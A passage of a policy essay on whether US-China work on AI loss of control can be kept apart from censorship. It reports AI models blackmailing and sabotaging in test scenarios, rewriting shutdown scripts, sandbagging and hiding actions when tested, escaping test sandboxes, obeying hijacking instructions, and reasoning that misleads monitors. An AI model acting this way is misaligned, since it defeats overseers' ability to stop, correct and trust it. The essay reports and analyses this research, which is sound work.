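Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also predict a model's detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. Some of the damage therefore seems to depend on how the model already connected one subject with another.

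Neither experiment involved politics, but some censorship may resemble the insecure code in that it teaches a model to mislead its users. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, it described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model that learns to invent such answers might also learn to deceive more generally. The security-class result gives some reason to expect less harm if the model instead learned to say openly that it could not discuss the subject.

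*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, comes closest to a direct test. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the results, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

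With no political or other trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The difference is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as a relative increase of almost 50%. The Tibet figure rests on 250 answers, five to each of 50 tasks. With 121 descriptions, about six would pass the 5% test for statistical significance by chance. The pattern is more persuasive than any single figure, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

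In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but anyone could open the panel because the site never checked who was logged in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike did not establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write bad code on purpose, and suggests instead that emergent misalignment is a plausible explanation, in which political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. Another possibility is that text about Tibet is rarer in the training data, or comes from worse sources. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed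 even stronger biases. This suggests that the bias can pass from one model to another through training data, but the result comes from the same team using the same method, so it is weaker support than an independent replication.

Insecure code is a failure of quality, and an operator can still switch off the model that wrote it. CrowdStrike's finding about refusals bears more directly on control. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. R1 would plan the code in detail in its written reasoning, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then reply that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike tested the raw model, without DeepSeek's app or outside filters, so the refusals came from the model itself. Researchers often read a model's reasoning to predict what it will do. In these cases the reasoning wrongly suggested that R1 would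 write the code, and political training is a likely reason for the mismatch.

None of this shows that a model trained on Party-approved answers is harder to stop. A better experiment, which neither Betley's group nor CrowdStrike ran, would train one copy of a model on approved answers about Taiwan, another on liberal answers and a third on neutral material, then order all three to stop halfway through a task.

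### Does control require teaching values?

Kutasov and colleagues studied what kind of training makes a model behave well when it has a chance to resist its operators. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which an AI could reach its goal, or avoid replacement, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations cut the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. The researchers then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice in line with its constitution. These worked about as well as the larger set with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a broader set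 of automated checks. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories concerned blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

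These results are a problem for the separation thesis. Training narrowly on the unwanted behaviour improved scores on that behaviour but not on the broader checks. The training that improved the broader checks was largely training in values. American and Chinese researchers working together on the most effective method would therefore be working on how to instil a moral outlook in a model.

It matters which values produced the improvement. To generate the better examples, the researchers gave Claude temporary instructions to defer to human decisions, to be honest and open, and to respect established rules. Beijing could accept most of that. But in the most successful set of instructions, the researchers also told Claude to respond to an unjust rule by "advocating loudly for the changing of that rule", while leaving the final decision to humans. A Chinese regulator would not want a chatbot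 to apply that instruction to the regulator's own rules. The researchers also tried deference alone, but the combination did better. A joint programme could leave out the advocacy, though this might weaken control. These results come from one company's models, however, and the researchers warn that the methods may work differently at other laboratories.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This could help the separation thesis, because a model trained on approved answers about Taiwan might apply the lesson only to Taiwan. But training a model to accept shutdown could have equally narrow effects and fail in situations unlike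 those in training.

Political and safety training may even weaken in the same situation, when a chatbot becomes an agent. Kutasov and colleagues blame much of Claude's misbehaviour on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which did not prepare the model to act through software tools. Anthony Ozerov, of the testing company Vals AI, reports a similar pattern for politics in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026). Chinese models typically refused less and endorsed fewer official positions when he ran them inside software for coding agents. If both kinds of training do weaken this way, research that fixed the problem for shutdown would probably help fix it for Party doctrine.

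Engineers can't yet predict which lessons a model will generalize beyond its training examples. Betley's group saw a model generalize a narrow lesson widely when nobody intended it, while Kutasov's group had to work hard to make an intended lesson generalize at all. The case for cleanly separating control from disputed values is therefore weak for joint research on training methods.

### Testing them apart

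Developers may train for control and content together, but testers can still measure them separately.

The US government has measured security and politics in the same report. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that another person's agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The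 DeepSeek models also echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI scored these separately, so a Chinese partner could reproduce the hijacking test and ignore the one on narratives. But the announcement grouped them together as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Hijacking and jailbreaking are also only partly about loss of control, since both involve a person getting the model to misbehave.

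In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot AI, that again covered both capability and censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had changed its questions, so these figures aren't comparable with September's. CAISI named R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 was also the most secure DeepSeek model in the September evaluation, so political control and resistance to attack don't necessarily trade off. The same refusal training might have strengthened both, but too few models have been tested to tell.

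American politicians still treat the subjects as one. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Chinese testers have produced clearer examples of separating control from disputed values. Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates dangers such as deception and self-replication. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), divides the risk of self-replication into three parts: the environment, such as the network and its access controls; the source of the threat, which is a mismatch between what people intended and what the system does; and capability, such as coding skill. An American laboratory could use this scheme unchanged because, much like intent alignment, it does not specify what people should intend.

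Concordia AI, an independent organisation that works on AI safety in China, went further in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it to test a new model but had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no category for political answers. The assessment compares DeepSeek's model with two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

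The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards, and in 12% with them. The US government would want to know both figures. A Chinese organisation has already run such tests on models from both countries, which is stronger evidence that rivals could share tests of control than anything in the conceptual argument.

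Concordia's category of harmful manipulation includes how readily a model agrees to persuade people on harmful topics, and the two governments would list different topics as harmful. A shared test run through a company's service might also measure its political filter along with its safety measures. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 646 politically sensitive prompts through the company's API, the connection that outside software uses, and found that the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Testing the model with and without the added safeguards, as Concordia did, helps to separate the filter's effects from those of the safety measures.

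### Measuring political refusal

Refusals to answer political questions can be measured too, although the rates depend heavily on the questions. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

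The gap shrank on less sensitive subjects, which is some evidence that it comes from political restrictions rather than weak technology. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest rate, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But Pan and Xu caution that such a comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

The rates are far lower on a wider range of social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused in 2.5% of cases in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. These refusals were concentrated on subjects sensitive in China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) likewise found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere.

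*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used a more precise design. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so the same petition could concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has found that human censors have similar priorities.

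In a separate comparison between countries, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues excluded the two most permissive American models. The experiment with swapped place names is better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

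It also suggests a way to look for political effects on control. Testers could order an agent to stop halfway through a task and change only the customer, from a company in Atlanta to a Uyghur charity or a ministry in Beijing. If the agent stopped equally often for all of them, its politics would not have affected that kind of control. If it stopped less often for some, both governments would have reason to worry, because whether a model followed an order to stop would depend on whom it was working for.

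Refusal is becoming a less useful measure. In tests in October 2026, Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse, though DeepSeek's latest still often does. Many instead endorse official positions in their answers, but some are openly critical. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most models, including American ones, leaned further towards Beijing when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English. Training data may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of Chinese media in training data, which suggests that China's controlled information system may influence models built elsewhere, although it does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. A tester therefore can't assume that a model reflects only the values its developer chose.

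### Models that recognise a test

In all these tests, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and this problem will probably grow as models improve. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on safety research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but that it had worked out when it was being tested.

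Chinese models have developed the same ability. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to nearly American levels within a few months. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of this awareness in its shutdown tests and advises caution in interpreting the results. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or too high if it treated the shutdown as part of a story.

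Reading the model's reasoning offers some protection, but that protection may not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but sharing them with a rival would raise the dual-use problem again.

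The training results may not hold for more capable models either. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they report having no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also acknowledge that their checks cannot rule out catastrophic action by even their better-behaved models. A more capable system might connect its political training with its attitude to shutdown in ways that today's models don't, or it might separate the two more.

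The two countries could test models together despite this uncertainty, because they could compare results and revise the tests as models change. A treaty, however, would have to rely on the results. If a future model could recognise an inspection, an inspector who saw it stop on command would learn little about whether it would stop when no inspector was there.

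## Chinese rules and Party texts: where control and political content are joined

An American who wants to test a Chinese model for loss of control, or to negotiate an agreement about it, needs a Chinese counterpart who works under Chinese rules. If those rules treated loss of control as a separate subject, with its own tests and responsible agency, the two governments could discuss it without discussing censorship. China already has separate tests and a responsible agency for political content, but its rules on loss of control are newer and mostly advisory.

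### The standard for political content

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began regulating AI because of its effect on what people see online. Its first two AI regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations" (the Chinese word *anquan* means both). Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the purpose of these evaluations was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

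The CAC took the same approach to chatbots. Singer and Sheehan (2025) recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the agency's first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars objected publicly while companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was softer. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, then wrote detailed requirements specifying how developers should comply.

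The national testing standard that puts core socialist values first has been in force since 1 November 2025. According to the China Media Project, it lists 31 "main safety and security risks". Developers must filter their training data and standardise how they label it. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month. Passing the regulator's standards is part of the registration that every public chatbot needs.

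One set of sample questions shows how broad the prohibitions are. A key body in the drafting process helped write the set, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, academic research or public art as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a danger to national security.

Singer and Sheehan report that the regulator, the CAC, enforces these rules with specialised teams that audit companies, focusing strongly on whether their models answer politically sensitive questions appropriately. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that the CAC is growing more confident it can control what models say. They also suggest that it may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's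 unapproved answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a viral post reaches millions.

A question bank works for political content because the regulator cares about the answers themselves. Testing for loss of control requires watching what an agent does, so China could not turn its content test into a control test just by adding questions.

### The Governance Framework

TC260 deals with loss of control mainly in another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a version every September since 2024, at first describing loss of control as a distant possibility and later as a present problem.

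The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the first two versions. The 2024 version already listed AI competing with humans for control as a possibility that could not be ruled out. In 2025 the drafters added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

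TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a boxed passage on behaviour already reported in AI models. Some models, when ordered to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. The framework warns that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a system, interrupt it and trust safety test results.

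An American safety researcher would recognise every item in that passage, and none depends on what a model says about Taiwan. The concern with interruption closely matches the first requirement of corrigibility, that a system should tolerate being switched off. Beijing also has reasons to worry about China's own models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

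Beyond its list of incidents, the new Framework warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee or control. The Framework calls for research towards agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks. It also describes agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, decide on their own to attack other computer systems.

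Loss of control is a recognised category, but the drafters have not separated it from illegal content. Under "model safety risks", the entry on models that deceive testers and refuse instructions directly follows one on attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes forbidden political content.

The vocabulary is slightly more encouraging, though it only resembles the distinction that the separation thesis needs. The drafters use "safety alignment" (安全对齐) for cases where a model fails to absorb safety rules during training, and "value alignment" (价值观对齐) for cases where false or biased training data distort its values and may lead it to produce illegal information. The first term contains *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the safety rules that a Chinese chatbot has to absorb include the political ones.

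Among the risks to AI supply chains, the Framework also lists countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. If American diplomats accepted the Framework as an agenda for talks on AI safety, the agenda would therefore include US chip controls.

The Framework also has much less legal force than the content standard. In the state television interview *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (CCTV News, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can use the non-binding Framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company can ignore its advice on shutdown without breaking any rule in the Framework itself, but it cannot lawfully release a chatbot to the public if the chatbot fails on core socialist values.

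Testing is less developed too. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the effectiveness of safety guardrails. Guardrails can mean political filters as well as limits on an agent, so this gap in testing can also concern political content. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. An outside laboratory could take part in the third-party checks if Beijing allowed it.

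The same committee, TC260, writes about both runaway agents and forbidden answers under the same regulator, the CAC, and no separate agency is responsible for the Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the bodies that helped TC260 draft the Framework under the CAC's guidance.

### Rules for agents

The clearest move towards separate treatment is in the rules for AI agents. Framework 3.0 devotes an appendix to managing their risks. Wen told CCTV News that this reflects a structural change in governance. Earlier rules dealt mostly with real-world behaviour and information that people put online, but an agent can act online and affect the physical world.

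In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and vulnerable systems. They also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

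The content rules have no equivalent to that last provision, which would give users at least some control over agents. Under the guidelines, a user in Beijing could overrule an agent that was about to delete a database, but that user cannot decide that a chatbot may discuss Tiananmen freely, because the state controls political content.

Agents may make the separation thesis easier to apply in China, because regulators wrote the content rules for systems that produce words, while an agent's worst failures are actions. If Chinese regulators develop a standard test for "operational loss of control", an American laboratory could probably run most of it.

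### The dispute over the company pledge

The signatories of the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI. They proposed a system for testing models under development, including red-teaming. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, took this as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about safeguards against "catastrophic AI risks", and called it "a surprising consensus". Singer and Sheehan compare the pledge with the commitments that companies from around the world made in Seoul in May 2024. They count 16 signatories rather than 17.

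Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks Singer has misread the key terms. In the content standard, red-teaming means asking a model the questions in the question bank. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew it was coming when they signed the pledge. The ten signatories contributed to the standard, as did two scientists who co-wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concludes that the pledge probably reflects the standard's definition of safety, which puts political security first.

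The China Media Project tested the effects of that view by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and instead contained a statement that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the traditional culture of every ethnic group. The response from Alibaba's Qwen3 included some programmes, but also government-sponsored ones and praise for Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". In the sample question set, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as undermining national unity.

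Colville's evidence makes the pledge a weaker sign that the companies worry about catastrophe, but it does not show that they are unconcerned. They have to meet the content standard whatever they think of it, so they have a commercial reason to help write it. The chatbots' answers would probably be the same whether or not Zhipu and DeepSeek took loss of control seriously.

Singer's reading needs support from what companies do. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an analysis by an American think tank, cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks internally without publishing the results. DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI's public assessment, which included loss of control and left out political answers. This is much better evidence of shared concern than the pledge, though it covers only one company. Even a company that shares Singer's fear of catastrophe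 can spend most of its compliance budget on political topics such as Taiwan. SCSP argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking a content rule, which can endanger the whole business, than about a dangerous capability that a future model might have.

### How the meaning of anquan widened

Part of the disagreement comes from a change in official language. For years Party leaders had promised to make AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". According to Sheehan, the context suggests that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. "Controllable" did not yet have much to do with whether a machine would stop when ordered to.

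The newer meaning came from scientists and their advisory committees. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, argued in a co-written paper that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly would lead to catastrophe by default. In September that year an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted similar wording in October 2023.

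The strongest sign of change was a short passage in the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a major meeting of Party leaders. It called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The passage came after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, in a subsection on public safety that also covered disaster relief. A different section briefly mentioned AI-generated content. Sheehan infers from this placement that *anquan* here referred to protection from large-scale threats to the public, not to what chatbots say.

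Although it is only one clause, this is the best evidence in any Party text that China's leaders can think about AI safety apart from censorship. An official explainer published afterwards mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. An article in the Party newspaper People's Daily came closer, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable.

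The old meaning is still in use alongside the new one. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. SCSP reports that he began with political security, including hostile forces that use synthetic audio, video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare". He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information. Chen also described advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a serious threat to China's infrastructure, which is largely a fear of AI that works as intended for someone else.

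China issued warnings about AI while dismissing American calls to slow its development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chinese officials who take AI risk seriously may not want the same remedy as worried Americans.

### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and urged close attention to its risks. The essay that Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published in November lists the speech's four points, which put control and cultural values under separate headings. The second point was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable, and the third was to encourage inclusiveness and mutual learning between civilisations.

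The phrase about human control was not new, but it has spread. TC260's new Framework and the Qiushi essay contain almost the same sentence, which calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Both texts probably repeat Xi's speech, so the three are probably not independent signs of concern. The repetition does show that the line has reached the people who write technical guidance. It does not answer SCSP's question about whose control Xi means.

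The essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) appeared on 16 November under the byline Qing Yuan. It deals with control and values in three passages.

The first is a warning about survival. The author writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The warning ends a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military accidents. The author adds that no country can deal with such risks alone. These statements are close to the shared interest that the separation thesis assumes, and they do not mention socialism or political content.

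Two paragraphs later, the author treats differences in values as a separate obstacle. The author argues that Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries see individual and public interests as bound together and care more about the right to develop. Countries therefore draw different ethical red lines, and their shared wish to govern AI does not automatically lead to shared rules. The examples include autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, but not loss of control. A supporter of the separation thesis could take this omission as a sign that Beijing sees less conflict of values over loss of control, though the author never says so.

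The third passage, in the essay's second part, makes the separation harder. The author accuses "individual countries" of imposing export controls, bypassing the United Nations in favour of small clubs and forcibly exporting "a single value standard". The author says this conduct has caused a loss of trust between major powers, which has held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. A shared test of loss of control would involve that kind of joint assessment, so a dispute over values could block cooperation on control even if engineers could separate the two perfectly.

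The essay's own recommendations also involve values. The author wants countries to respect each other's choice of governance model, but also wants "the common values of all humanity", an official Chinese slogan, to shape the values of AI. An American negotiator might reasonably see that as another attempt to export a value standard.

The author also proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday public services, and building trust from there. Loss of control is missing from this list too. De Luca-Baratta and Castro expected a shared danger to be a good starting point for rivals because it required so little trust, whereas the Qiushi author apparently expects trust to come first.

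### How much authority the essay has

According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

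The cautious reading fits the earlier documents better. The commentary on the CAC's website had already connected loss of control with human survival, and Framework 3.0 calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development". The Qiushi article gave an existing concern a more prestigious platform, which still matters because an official who wants to work on the problem can now cite the Party's leading journal.

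Qiushi's website republished the first part of the essay on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), by 是说新语. The new version kept the warning about survival, so an editor is unlikely to have overlooked it the first time. The complaint about a single value standard is missing only because the website left out the whole second part, so its absence does not indicate a softer position.

### Who is responsible for what

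Responsibility for political content is fairly clear. The CAC writes most of the rules, registers models and audits their answers, while the Ministry of State Security handles domestic political security. The agencies most concerned with spreading AI through the economy are the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. SCSP warns that these roles overlap, since the industry ministry also signed the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

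China has no regulator for frontier risk equivalent to the CAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology, whose experts wrote the 2021 norms, jointly issued China's trial rules for ethics review. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests AI models for deception and self-replication. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in early 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. SCSP judges that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. The CAC supervises the committee behind the Framework and, with other agencies, issued the guidelines on agents, so the regulator with the most power over content also has considerable influence over control.

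For some purposes, a foreign partner could work with the frontier-risk community without dealing with the censors. Diplomats can discuss runaway AI with the foreign ministry, which has a senior official for AI affairs. American testers could work with Shanghai AI Laboratory on tests for self-replication without seeing the CAC's question bank, and the results would be useful even if the laboratory had no power to act on them. Joint research on training methods is riskier, because companies that must satisfy the content standard could also use the results.

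A binding agreement would need an institution that can make companies obey. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that a new body for frontier safety would be a strong sign of Beijing's intentions, but noted that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI and that creating one would take much political bargaining. Unless such a body gains real power over developers, the obvious candidate to enforce a treaty is the CAC, which already decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use and checks their answers about Taiwan. American inspectors checking an off switch could then be working with the same regulator that enforces political content rules.

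## What Chinese scientists have signed, and what signatures can show

Chinese regulators deal with runaway AI and forbidden political answers through the same agency, but Chinese scientists have mostly kept the two subjects apart when writing with Western colleagues. Since 2023, some of them have signed at least seven joint statements about catastrophic risks from AI, so experts from both countries can evidently agree on how to describe the danger. The signatures are weaker evidence that their governments would accept the same description.

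### The statements in order

The first and shortest statement was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, the advocate of co-alignment. The statement offers no remedy and doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who feared only that AI would be used to engineer viruses could have signed it.

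The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Zhang convened the meeting with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, released the statement in English and Chinese as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories warned that future systems "may escape human control altogether". They asked governments to require registration of models above some level of capability, independent audits of developers, and red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They also wanted leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

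The scientists left the red lines blank at Ditchley and filled them in when they met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

1. Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
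2. Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

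Developers would have to show that their models would not cross these lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Each country would register large models and training runs, and access to global markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from mainland China, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance.

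In Venice that September, the scientists asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", distinct from their competition over AI capabilities, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). National authorities would share plans for AI emergencies. Before deploying a very capable model, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into ways of checking such claims. Separating safety from competition over capabilities is different from the separation thesis, and the scientists did not discuss whether control could be separated from disputed values.

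The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, concentrated on AI systems that deceive people. The scientists wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) contrasts this with the earlier IDAIS statements, which treated the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories called for safety assurance from developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour.

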